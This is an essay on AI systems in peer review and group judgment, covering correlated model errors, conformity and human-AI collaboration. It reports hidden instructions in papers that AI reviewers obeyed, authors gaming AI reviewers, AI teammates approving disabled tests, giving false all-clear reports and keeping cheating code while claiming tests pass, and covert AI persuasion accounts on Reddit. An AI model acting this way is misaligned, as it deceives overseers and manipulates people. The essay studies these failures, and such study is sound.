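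A text detector would be a poor replacement. Research that Kim and colleagues cite found that detectors often misclassify human reviews polished by AI as AI-written. Even if a detector wrongly flagged only 1% of reviews, that would be more than 500 out of 53,000. Li points out that a reviewer can always claim to have used AI only for polishing, and a journal can't easily prove otherwise.

A ban, like Wikipedia's, gives people who break it a reason to hide what they did. *Fighting Fire with Fire* calls this undisclosed use "shadow AI", and editors can hardly observe or measure it. Secrecy makes the reviews harder to correct, because an editor who doesn't know that a model supplied a criticism won't know to check it for the faults such models often have.

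Some ICML respondents wanted a total ban because any permitted use tends to expand. Others thought that restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Many proposed judging the review and penalising reviewers for false or careless claims, whatever tool they had used. That rule is easier to enforce because the evidence is in the review, although someone still has to check it. Conferences could also supply an approved model and record its use, but reviewers could still use other models privately.

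### Repeatability and manipulation

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so it can give the same paper a different score on another run. If it would recommend a borderline paper in 60% of runs, two runs would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). King and Worthington generated one review of each manuscript in each setup, so their study does not show how much Claude's reviews would vary between runs. GPT-5.5 was a very consistent judge in their comparisons, but most of those were apparently not close.

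Different models can disagree widely. The web page *Research Analysis* compares three AI reviewers that scored the same papers on a six-point scale. Their highest and lowest scores for a paper were 2.4 points apart on average, and for 49% of the papers the gap was at least three points. Much of this came from some reviewers consistently scoring higher than others, with averages ranging from 2.3 to 4.2. A conference that used only one of them could accept or reject a paper because that model tends to give high or low scores.

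When a conference ranks papers by average score, the reviewer whose scores vary most from paper to paper has the most influence, however generous it is. *Research Analysis* is therefore only partly right to warn that averaging lets the generous reviewer outweigh the others. A reviewer who adds two points to every paper leaves their order unchanged, and the conference can subtract the two points. Correcting for differences in how much scores vary requires knowing each model's usual scores, which may shift when its developer updates it.

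An author can also deliberately try to influence an AI reviewer. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) raises this problem, and ICML's trap shows how one kind of manipulation works. The trap flagged about 1,800 reviews across both policies in which a model had apparently followed hidden instructions and the reviewer had left the result in the text. The organisers asked only for harmless phrases, but an author could use the same method to ask for praise.

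Conferences can remove hidden text before a model reads a paper. Visible writing that raises a model's rating of a paper without improving the research will be harder to deal with. An example is a confident paragraph on each item the model tends to check. Confident writing also sways human reviewers, but an author can rarely test a draft on them beforehand, while anyone with access to the same AI reviewer can revise a paper until the criticism stops.

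### When a score becomes a mark of credibility

An AI reviewer may be reliable for one kind of judgment and misleading for another. The philosopher Carole Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, describes how people lose sight of this difference through what she calls "inference by false ascent". Someone designs a measure for a specific purpose, others redescribe it in more general terms, and people then use it for anything the general description seems to cover.

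The journal impact factor, which is based on citations, began as a way to help librarians decide which journals to buy. Some people came to treat it as a general measure of scientific impact, and then used it to judge individual articles and their authors. But a journal's impact factor is weak evidence about any particular paper in it.

Lee's main example is a set of machine-learning models that predict whether a study will replicate, meaning that a new study will find the same result. Their developers trained them on 96 studies that researchers had tried to replicate, using the replication teams' own verdicts on whether each attempt had succeeded. Those verdicts nearly always depended on whether the new study, taken alone, had a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The models were 65% to 78% accurate in tests on other studies.

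A study can fail by that standard and still support the original finding. Suppose 62 of 100 patients prefer a new drug to an old one. If patients had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, which is below the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. A smaller replication finds the same proportion, 31 of 50, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, so the replication counts as a failure. Together, though, the studies show 93 of 150 patients preferring the new drug, which chance would match or exceed only about 0.4% of the time, so the failed replication makes the original claim more credible.

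The replication rate in the original replication project depended heavily on the standard used. The teams judged that 39% of the studies had replicated, but 68% had a significant effect in the original direction when researchers combined the old and new data. The models' developers nevertheless promoted the models as a way to improve confidence in findings. According to Lee, they presented a prediction of one kind of verdict as a guide to a broader question, for which it was unreliable.

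King and Worthington studied reviews meant to help authors improve drafts. An editor would make a similar mistake by treating the success of those reviews as proof that AI systems can identify which papers deserve publication. Spichak reports in *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* that the company QED Science has already used its AI tool to rank the top 1% of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The ranking may be sound, but only a test of the tool as a ranking method could show that.

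Lee wants scientific communities to ask what each tool is for and how reliable it is for that purpose, and to keep criticising the answers. She draws on Longino's account of objectivity, so she treats an AI reviewer as something the community should examine, not as a neutral judge above it.

Even a tool that does its intended job well changes what authors do. Hullman discusses one possible criterion for review, whether a result holds up when authors repeat the analysis with slightly different choices. Economics papers commonly include about 50 such checks. She cites a formal model in which journals would need to require about 7,000 to keep false findings at the same rate, now that AI makes analyses so easy to run. If a journal still required only 50, authors could have an AI system search for an analysis that passed.

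Raising the requirement would not solve the problem, because every fixed criterion leaves something out. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the older Earth-centred one but at first less accurate, so a reviewer that ranked theories by accuracy would have favoured the wrong one. Hullman thinks no reviewer based on detectable criteria can resist gaming, so she disagrees with researchers who want to keep AI reviewers out until they can. She wants developers to state what each criterion is supposed to show and how it should affect a decision, so that authors and editors can dispute it. She thinks leaving the final decision to a person isn't enough, because the machine's list of faults has already directed that person's attention.

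### Is human review any better?

Defenders of AI review reply that human reviewers have most of these faults too. Turner cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who argues that AI should be compared with the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid. This reviewer may also misread papers, favour familiar methods and reward signs of quality that authors know how to produce.

There is good evidence for this reply. In 2014, NeurIPS gave the same papers to two independent committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. In another experiment, which Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had deliberately inserted. *Just Ask the Model* compared ratings of 60 working papers in economics and other social sciences, and found that GPT-5 Pro agreed with human experts at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. That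 is a low standard if the experts disagree widely, but journals now operate by it.

AI reviewers can be manipulated in ways that human reviewers cannot. An AI reviewer may obey invisible instructions in a paper, and authors can consult it hundreds of times before submitting. Human faults also vary from one reviewer to the next, while a single model used by many journals could repeat the same error in all of them. Even if AI systems often review better than tired volunteers, a journal could still have good reason to keep some of the volunteers.

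Turner would let AI systems do more to improve papers but leave the decision to publish with an editor who is accountable for it. King and Worthington suggest one way to do this. A journal would publish an official review prompt. Authors would use it to improve their papers, then submit them with the last AI review and a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor would also see a second AI review from a private prompt, and would ask human reviewers about hard cases.

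Authors can easily game AI reviewers by rehearsing with them, but this could make some of that rehearsal useful, because authors would correct real errors before taking up anyone else's time. Bloom tried something similar with a paper he had already submitted to a journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it earlier.

The same arrangement would let other authors run the official prompt repeatedly and submit only the most favourable review. If a weak paper had a 30% chance of a favourable review on each run, five runs would give it an 83% chance of at least one. A journal could prevent this by running the official prompt itself on the submitted version and keeping the first result.

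## How much is agreement among AI systems worth?

When a journal receives nine favourable AI reviews of a paper, its confidence in publishing should depend on how likely the reviewers were to make the same mistake. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they erred independently, but nine reviews could be worth little more than one if the reviewers all tended to miss the same flaws.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

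The mathematical case for asking several judges goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and they err independently. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than any single judge, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of judges grows.

If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and exactly two are right in 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right 90.1% of the time. The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than a single judge when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

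The result depends heavily on the reviewers making their errors independently. Suppose nine AI reviewers are each still right on 70% of papers, but a fifth of the papers mislead all nine. On the other papers, each reviewer is independently right 87.5% of the time. The majority is now right on about 80% of papers instead of 90%, and adding reviewers cannot raise that above 80%.

Unanimous verdicts lose even more accuracy. If the reviewers were independent, about one unanimous verdict in 2,000 would be wrong. In this example 45% are wrong, because the reviewers agree on every paper that misleads them but on only 30% of the rest.

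### The effective number of judges

A standard formula from statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The average of n independent judgments has 1/n of the variance (a measure of random spread) of a single judgment. Correlated errors multiply the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)r. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy.

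For nine reviewers with a correlation of r = 0.6, the effective number of independent reviewers is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.6) = 9/5.8, or about 1.6. As the number of reviewers grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation it can never exceed about 1.7.

The formula assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated, and it is only a rough guide to votes because it describes the noise in an average. In the example with misleading papers, r is about 0.58 and the nine reviewers again count as 1.6 independent reviewers, yet their majority is right slightly more often than a majority of three independent reviewers.

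*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with the same average correlation could raise that number only to about 2.6. A second method that does not assume equal correlations gave 2.16.

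The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where models with the same error rates voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine real models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Human judges also share errors, though apparently fewer. In Kohli's estimates, ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the set of sentences. But the human majority defined the right answers, so a mistake that most people made would not count as an error.

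### How often different models make the same mistake

Models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. A journal that chose the best available models for its panel could therefore end up with less independent reviewers.

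Taking a vote may be worse than asking the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

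Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, so by the formula the three count as about 1.2 forecasters. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of the models' correlation may reflect bad luck, since forecasters who all reasonably expect an event will err in the same direction if it doesn't happen.

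Models may also fail together because some questions are hard. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) studied 27,842 questions and found a median agreement between models of 0.498 after correcting for chance. When Zinner also adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the remaining median correlation was −0.018, or practically zero. Yet Kohli attributed only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty.

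Kohli's study measured a question's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, while Zinner's inferred it from how the models performed. A question that misleads every model but almost no people therefore counts as difficult under Zinner's method and as a shared blind spot under Kohli's. Under either classification, adding a person to the panel might help, but adding more models would not.

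*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a "hivemind effect" among AI reviewers built on GPT-5.1 and Claude, which assessed 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers also reused phrases across papers. For example, "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

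Correlated scores are weaker evidence than correlated errors, because two excellent reviewers would also give similar scores. Baumann and colleagues therefore looked at 8,015 ICLR papers that had both human reviews and reviews a detector had labelled AI-written. Given a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, average human scores would rank the accepted one higher 82% of the time, and average AI scores 71% of the time. However, human reviews were far more common at the conference, so the human averages usually drew on more scores.

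There is also evidence that AI reviewers disagree. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four models to review 200 articles that leading journals had published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. When the articles contained a planted flaw, the models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%.

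This doesn't show that the models' errors are independent. A harsh reviewer and a lenient one can overlook the same flaws, and the weakest model may have caught only flaws that the strongest also caught. To find out how much each extra model added, one would need to know which flaws all four missed.

### Nine AI adjudicators and a rejected paper

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (December 2026) reported that nine AI adjudicators, given reviews by other AI systems, unanimously recommended accepting a paper that a conference had rejected. When they read the original human reviews instead, most agreed with the conference.

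In *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), Wei, Mueller and colleagues used AI systems to repeat the review process for 1,404 past submissions to six machine-learning conferences. The reviews were experimental and did not affect any real decisions. Together, eight AI reviewers from different model families scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Even together, the eight missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers had raised.

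The study did not show that the conference was right to reject the paper. It used recorded human judgments as the standard, and the disagreements between the two NeurIPS committees in 2014 showed that such judgments can be wrong. According to Newsroom America, the study's main measure of missed weaknesses also gave the AI reviewers no credit for valid concerns that only they had raised.

The adjudicators also reached unanimous verdicts on other papers. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones. Some of that gap is expected, because the conference based its decisions on the human reviews. The AI reviews led the adjudicators to different decisions, but only an independent check of the papers could show which decisions were better.

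### When AI systems see one another's answers

Discussion among AI reviewers may not correct these errors. In experiments by Wei, Mueller and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores moved closer together after they read each other's reviews, but no closer to human scores. The reviewers may have given too much weight to the majority.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested this by adapting an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran on people in the 1950s. Asch asked volunteers which of three lines matched another in length, after actors in the room had all given the same wrong answer. The volunteers went along with the actors about 32% of the time.

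Soffer and colleagues gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with seven invented responses that all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched from their own answer to the majority's in 13.3% of cases when the responses had no group labels. The rate rose to 17.4% when the researchers described the majority as fellow AI systems. It was 11.8% when they described the majority as human, too close to the unlabelled rate to count as a real difference.

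A single dissenter helped the models less than it had helped people. In Asch's experiment, one actor who gave the correct answer reduced conformity to about 5.5%. A correct dissenter did not clearly reduce the models' conformity when it came from the same group as the wrong majority. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the dissenter did not, conformity rose to 21.4%, averaged over several kinds of group. An AI reviewer might therefore discount a human objection if the other AI reviewers all disagreed with it.

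Asking the models to reason before answering halved the basic rate of conformity, to 6.7%, and the extra influence of fellow AI systems was no longer statistically significant. All 12 models had publicly downloadable weights, so the leading commercial systems may behave differently. The experiment also used only majorities that were wrong, so a model that never changed its mind would do well on it but be useless in a community that depends on members learning from each other.

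### How a group can settle too soon

Even inquirers who feel no pressure to conform can agree on a wrong answer too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model in which everyone is honest and reasons correctly from the evidence they see.

His inquirers choose between a familiar option with known results and a new one that may be better or worse. Each starts with some degree of belief that the new option is better, and tries it if they think it probably is. All of them then see their own results and those of their neighbours in a network, update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and choose again. If everyone wrongly comes to think the new option is worse, nobody tries it any more, and the group never discovers its mistake.

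Suppose an old drug cures 50% of patients. Three doctors know that a new drug cures either 60% or 40%, and it actually cures 60%. Anna and Ben each start 60% confident that the new drug is better, and Carla starts 80% confident. Each tries it on ten patients. Anna and Ben are unlucky and cure only four each, while Carla cures five.

Each cure multiplies the odds in favour of the new drug by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Four cures and six failures therefore divide the odds by 2.25. If all three doctors share their results, everyone sees two such runs of bad luck. Carla's odds fall from 4 to about 0.8, or 44% confidence. Anna's and Ben's confidence falls to 23%, and all three give up on the better drug for good.

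Now suppose Anna and Carla each talk only to Ben. Carla does not hear about Anna's patients, so she remains 64% confident and keeps using the drug. Ben stops, but he can still see Carla's results. If she cures six patients out of ten in each of the next two rounds, his confidence returns to 60% and he starts using the drug again.

In Zollman's simulations, groups in which everyone shared results with everyone else settled on an option faster than groups in which each member had only two neighbours, but they were more likely to choose the worse option. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, varied the model's settings and found that this effect occurred mainly on hard problems, where there are few inquirers, each test is small and the two options are nearly equal. On easier problems, full communication was faster and did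 little harm. Zollman found in a 2010 paper that if inquirers start with extreme opinions, restricting communication can make a group less reliable, because they stick with bad options for too long.

### Venues where AI systems review one another

These problems matter most where AI systems do most of the reviewing, as on MoltJournal, aiXiv and the Chicago site Agent4Science, which is separate from the Agents4Science conference. A reviewer there may share the author's errors as well as those of the other reviewers.

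Suppose an AI author and an AI reviewer would each accept 20% of the false claims in a field. If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses 20% of the false claims that the author accepts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the reviewer misses 49% of them (0.2 + 0.36 × 0.8), even though it still accepts only 20% of false claims overall.

When Kim, Garg and colleagues used language models to grade other models, the graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. An AI author may also be able to tailor a paper to AI reviewers. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers using an earlier AI review, AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average, although the science was the same.

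AI agents can read each other's results almost as soon as they appear, so an AI-only venue may come close to Zollman's fully connected group. Copies of one model may also start with similar opinions, leaving few dissenters like Carla to continue with an unpopular approach. But such a venue could run far more tests than a small group of doctors, which Rosenstock and colleagues' results suggest would reduce the danger. More tests would not help if every agent misread the evidence in the same way, a case Zollman's model doesn't cover.

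Törnberg proposes that such venues give editorial authority to agents with a good record, but warns that performance measures can encourage conformity. If a venue rated reviewers by how often they agreed with the final decision, it would penalise a reviewer who found an error the others had missed. Communication can also help AI agents coordinate misconduct, as agents being tested at OpenAI did in July 2026.

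### Getting more independent judgments

The simplest way to reduce shared errors is to choose reviewers from different model families, but this seems to help only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied pairs drawn from 15 models, using probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to work out which claims each model treated as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, this share was slightly higher for mixed pairs than for pairs from the same family.

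Two models can accept the same false claim by coincidence as well as through correlated errors. In the example of the author and reviewer, where each accepts 20% of false claims, 9.8% get past both if the correlation is 0.36 and 8.2% if it is 0.26. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but each accepted only 15% of false claims, 6.8% would get past both. Replacing a weak reviewer with a better one from the same family can therefore help more than replacing it with an equally weak one from another company. Company names are also a poor guide to independence, since the three most closely correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies.

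Soffer and colleagues, like Törnberg, recommend recording judgments before discussion. This prevents conformity in the first round and shows who changed their mind later, but it cannot remove errors that the reviewers shared from the start. Wei, Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions against conforming, and none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

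Human reviewers can add more independence than additional AI reviewers. By the effective-number formula, eight AI reviewers with r = 0.6 count as 1.54 judges, and a ninth raises this to just 1.55. If the ninth is instead an equally accurate person whose errors are independent of theirs, the panel counts as 1.9 judges with equal weights, or 2.5 if the person's judgment gets about 40% of the weight. Real human errors will overlap somewhat with the models', especially if the person reads the AI reviews first.

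An editor can also ignore the vote and use AI reviews to find objections to investigate. In the Colombian law test, at least one model nearly always had the right answer, even when the majority was wrong. One reviewer's objection that the training and test data overlap should therefore count for more than eight recommendations to accept, because the editor can check it by comparing the files. This works best for objections that are easy to check.

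Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models about opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were. But the test misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a venue would need other evidence to detect those errors.

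## How do AI members affect the judgment of the people they work with?

A person who joins a panel of AI reviewers adds an independent judgment only if the AI systems have not already shaped it. Similarly, volunteers who rate AI-written notes and maintainers who read AI-written code can correct an AI participant only if they keep judging for themselves.

AI members can improve people's judgment by supplying information they lacked. They can also weaken it, if people accept claims they would otherwise have checked. People agree with the AI system more often in both cases, so a rise in agreement doesn't show which has happened. To tell the difference, an experiment has to record what people thought before they heard from the AI system and include cases where the system was wrong.

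### Groups that settle on a shared description

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) formed 24-member groups of people and AI agents and showed every member the same abstract tangram figure. In each of 40 rounds, members met a random partner and each wrote one sentence describing the figure. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. People earned more money for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not which partners were.

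| AI agents in the group | People in the group | Similarity of the final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on different words. The group with 3 agents settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit", and the agents seemed to move further towards the people's wording than the people did towards theirs, though with so few agents this could be chance. In every group with more agents, the people moved further than the agents did. The group with 18 agents settled on words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and its six human members were less happy with the result than the people in the group with 3 agents.

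The agents never argued for their wording. They were copies of one model, so they described the figure in similar terms from the start, and they changed their descriptions less than people did. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller, less consistent model for 8 of the 24 members, the final similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53.

Afterwards, people reviewed nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner was human, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. They were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, when they believed the partner was an AI agent. In the group with 18 agents, people were instead 0.9 points more willing to adopt a sentence they attributed to an agent, but this result comes from six people. The study also did not assign these beliefs at random, so people may have guessed that an agent wrote a sentence because they already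 disliked it.

The number of people in each condition is consistent with a single group, so one unusual group could account for any row of the table. The figure also had no correct description, and people were paid to match their partners, so it made sense for them to move towards a majority of agents. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would give up a correct judgment.

### Advice from several AI systems

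Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used questions with known answers. Each of their 348 participants, recruited online in Japan, made one kind of prediction about 50 real cases, either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each case, participants gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AI systems, and then gave a final answer. Every AI adviser was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while participants were right 64% of the time before they saw advice.

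Three advisers helped more than one adviser did on two of the three tasks. In the income task, final accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect. The table below covers only cases where the majority of a three-adviser panel contradicted a person's initial answer.

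| Task | Adopted correct advice, panel unanimous | Adopted correct advice, panel split | Kept own correct answer, panel unanimous | Kept own correct answer, panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

People accepted more good advice from a unanimous panel than from a split one, but they also accepted more bad advice. Suppose a panel contradicts someone on 100 income cases and is right on 60 of them. At the rates for a split panel, the person gets about 52 cases right and catches 24 of the panel's 40 errors. At the rates for a unanimous panel, the person gets about 62 right but catches only 8 errors, and so barely serves as a check on the AI systems.

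The rates come from different cases, and the cases that all three advisers got wrong may have been especially misleading. But a community most needs its human members on those cases. An editor with several favourable AI reviews is in much the same position, and the reviews may agree only because the models share errors.

Some participants described following the majority as a reasonable bet, while others felt pressure. One wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along." When one of five advisers dissented, people switched to the majority's answer less often than when all five agreed, on at least two of the tasks, and their accuracy still improved after they read the advice. When the panel split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. A journal that shows AI reviews to its editor could therefore make sure the editor sees any dissenting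 review, and ask for the editor's own view beforehand.

### AI partners at work

Most people who work with an AI system have no known correct answers to check against. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave 2,234 Americans 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each worked with either another person or an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could chat, write text, and choose or generate images in the same workspace.

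People with an AI partner each produced 50% more ads than people with a human partner. Human pairs made more ads per team, about 7.7 compared with 5.8 for a person and an agent. Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI teams' texts were also more similar to one another. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on X, where they drew nearly five million views. Ads from both kinds of team performed about equally well.

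In Ju and Aral's experiment, people with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner, with more instructions and less small talk, but made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. They may have edited less because the agent's text needed less work, or because they no longer read it closely. Ju and Aral planted no errors in the agent's work, so the results fit either explanation. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment also can't show how much the agent added to what a person would have done without it.

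In another experiment, the most useful AI partner worsened the group's discussion. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into three-member chat groups in which up to two members were AI agents, without telling anyone about the agents. Some agents were supportive, while others were contrarian and questioned what people said. Participants did a task alone, discussed it with their group for ten minutes, then did it alone again.

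Adding one contrarian AI agent to a group of two people lowered their psychological safety, the sense that it is safe to speak up, by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups. Raters also scored the discussion 0.86 standard deviations lower, whereas a supportive agent raised that score by 0.59. Yet only the contrarian agent improved people's own answers on a task with an expert solution, which was to rank salvaged items by their usefulness after a crash in freezing weather. People who had talked with one contrarian agent improved by 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups.

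The gain on the survival task may have come from the objecting agent telling people something new about surviving the cold, or from its objections making them reconsider. A supportive agent brought no such gain, which suggests that the objections mattered, though that agent may also not have shared what it knew. Neither the creative nor the ethical tasks showed a clear gain. Still, a community that chose its AI members by how well its discussions went would have picked the wrong agent for the survival task.

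### Do AI teammates report problems?

People often have to decide whether to rely on an AI teammate's report or check for themselves. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 240 team tasks in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. In most tasks, a scripted teammate caused trouble, for example by falsifying a result or pressing for an unsafe shortcut. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, so a failure was unlikely to reflect a lack of skill.

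With one difficult teammate, the five leading models passed at least 93% of the tests on refusing unsafe requests and reporting misconduct. Some were less reliable in larger teams. When one teammate asked for approval to switch off a required software test, Claude Opus 5.5 approved the request in 22% of runs. When four or more teammates backed the request, it approved in 43% to 48% of runs. With fifteen neutral teammates, the rate was only 8%, so the increase came from teammates' support for the request rather than the size of the team. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved it.

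In another test, the model reviewed its teammates' code and logs. One teammate had deleted log entries that revealed a forbidden change to the tests. With sixteen teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 opened only some of the logs, missed the deletion, and made a claim about all the logs in 74% of runs. The researchers call this a false all-clear. It never happened with one or four teammates. The leading models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log, so the failures came from incomplete checking rather than reluctance to report problems.

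Models also left faults in place when they took over work from a weaker model that had cheated. The leading models failed 56 of 165 such coding tasks, and in 44 of those failures the finished code still contained the cheat. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 kept a line that existed only to satisfy a faulty test, then reported that all the tests passed.

The teammates in these tasks were scripts or other AI systems, so the results don't show how people would respond. But when an agent wrongly reports that everything is fine, a human colleague has a reason to stop checking. A list of the files the agent opened would be a better guide than its summary, and software can record one automatically.

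### AI systems as mediators

In deliberation, an AI system can influence a group by writing down what its members supposedly agree on. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024 and named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses those predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statements. Members vote and write criticisms, and the system revises the statement.

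*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) puts the 2023 trial's sample at 5,734 UK residents. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards. Members' criticism changed what the system wrote, and the revised statements gave minority views more weight than their numbers alone would have.

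These results measure approval, and a question about the voting age has no agreed correct answer to check them against. People's views may have moved closer because they learned from each other's reasons, or because a well-written compromise was easy to accept. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation* also cites an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not want deliberation aimed at consensus. A system that searches for the statement people will endorse may hide a disagreement that they needed to keep discussing.

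Everyone in the original trial had agreed to take part, so it could not show whether using AI discourages people from joining. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* later reported a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were not shown any AI statements, so they might have changed their minds after trying it. But if sceptics stay away, a group loses the members most likely to criticise the AI system's drafts.

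*Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit, since people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save attention, but it would also remove the human criticism that improved the Habermas Machine's statements, unless people examined what their representatives had agreed to.

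### Undisclosed accounts in a debate forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta".

The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The system wrote sixteen drafts for each post and picked one, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. Some comments used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's past posts. Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, and generic ones 17%. Comments from a model trained to match the forum's style earned a delta 9% of the time, compared with 3% for ordinary human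 comments.

The human figure is an average that includes hasty replies, whereas each AI comment was the best of sixteen. Even so, the generic comments did better than about 96% of the forum's most successful regular debaters. More than half of the posts were later deleted, and the researchers left these out. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments in all, or about 8%.

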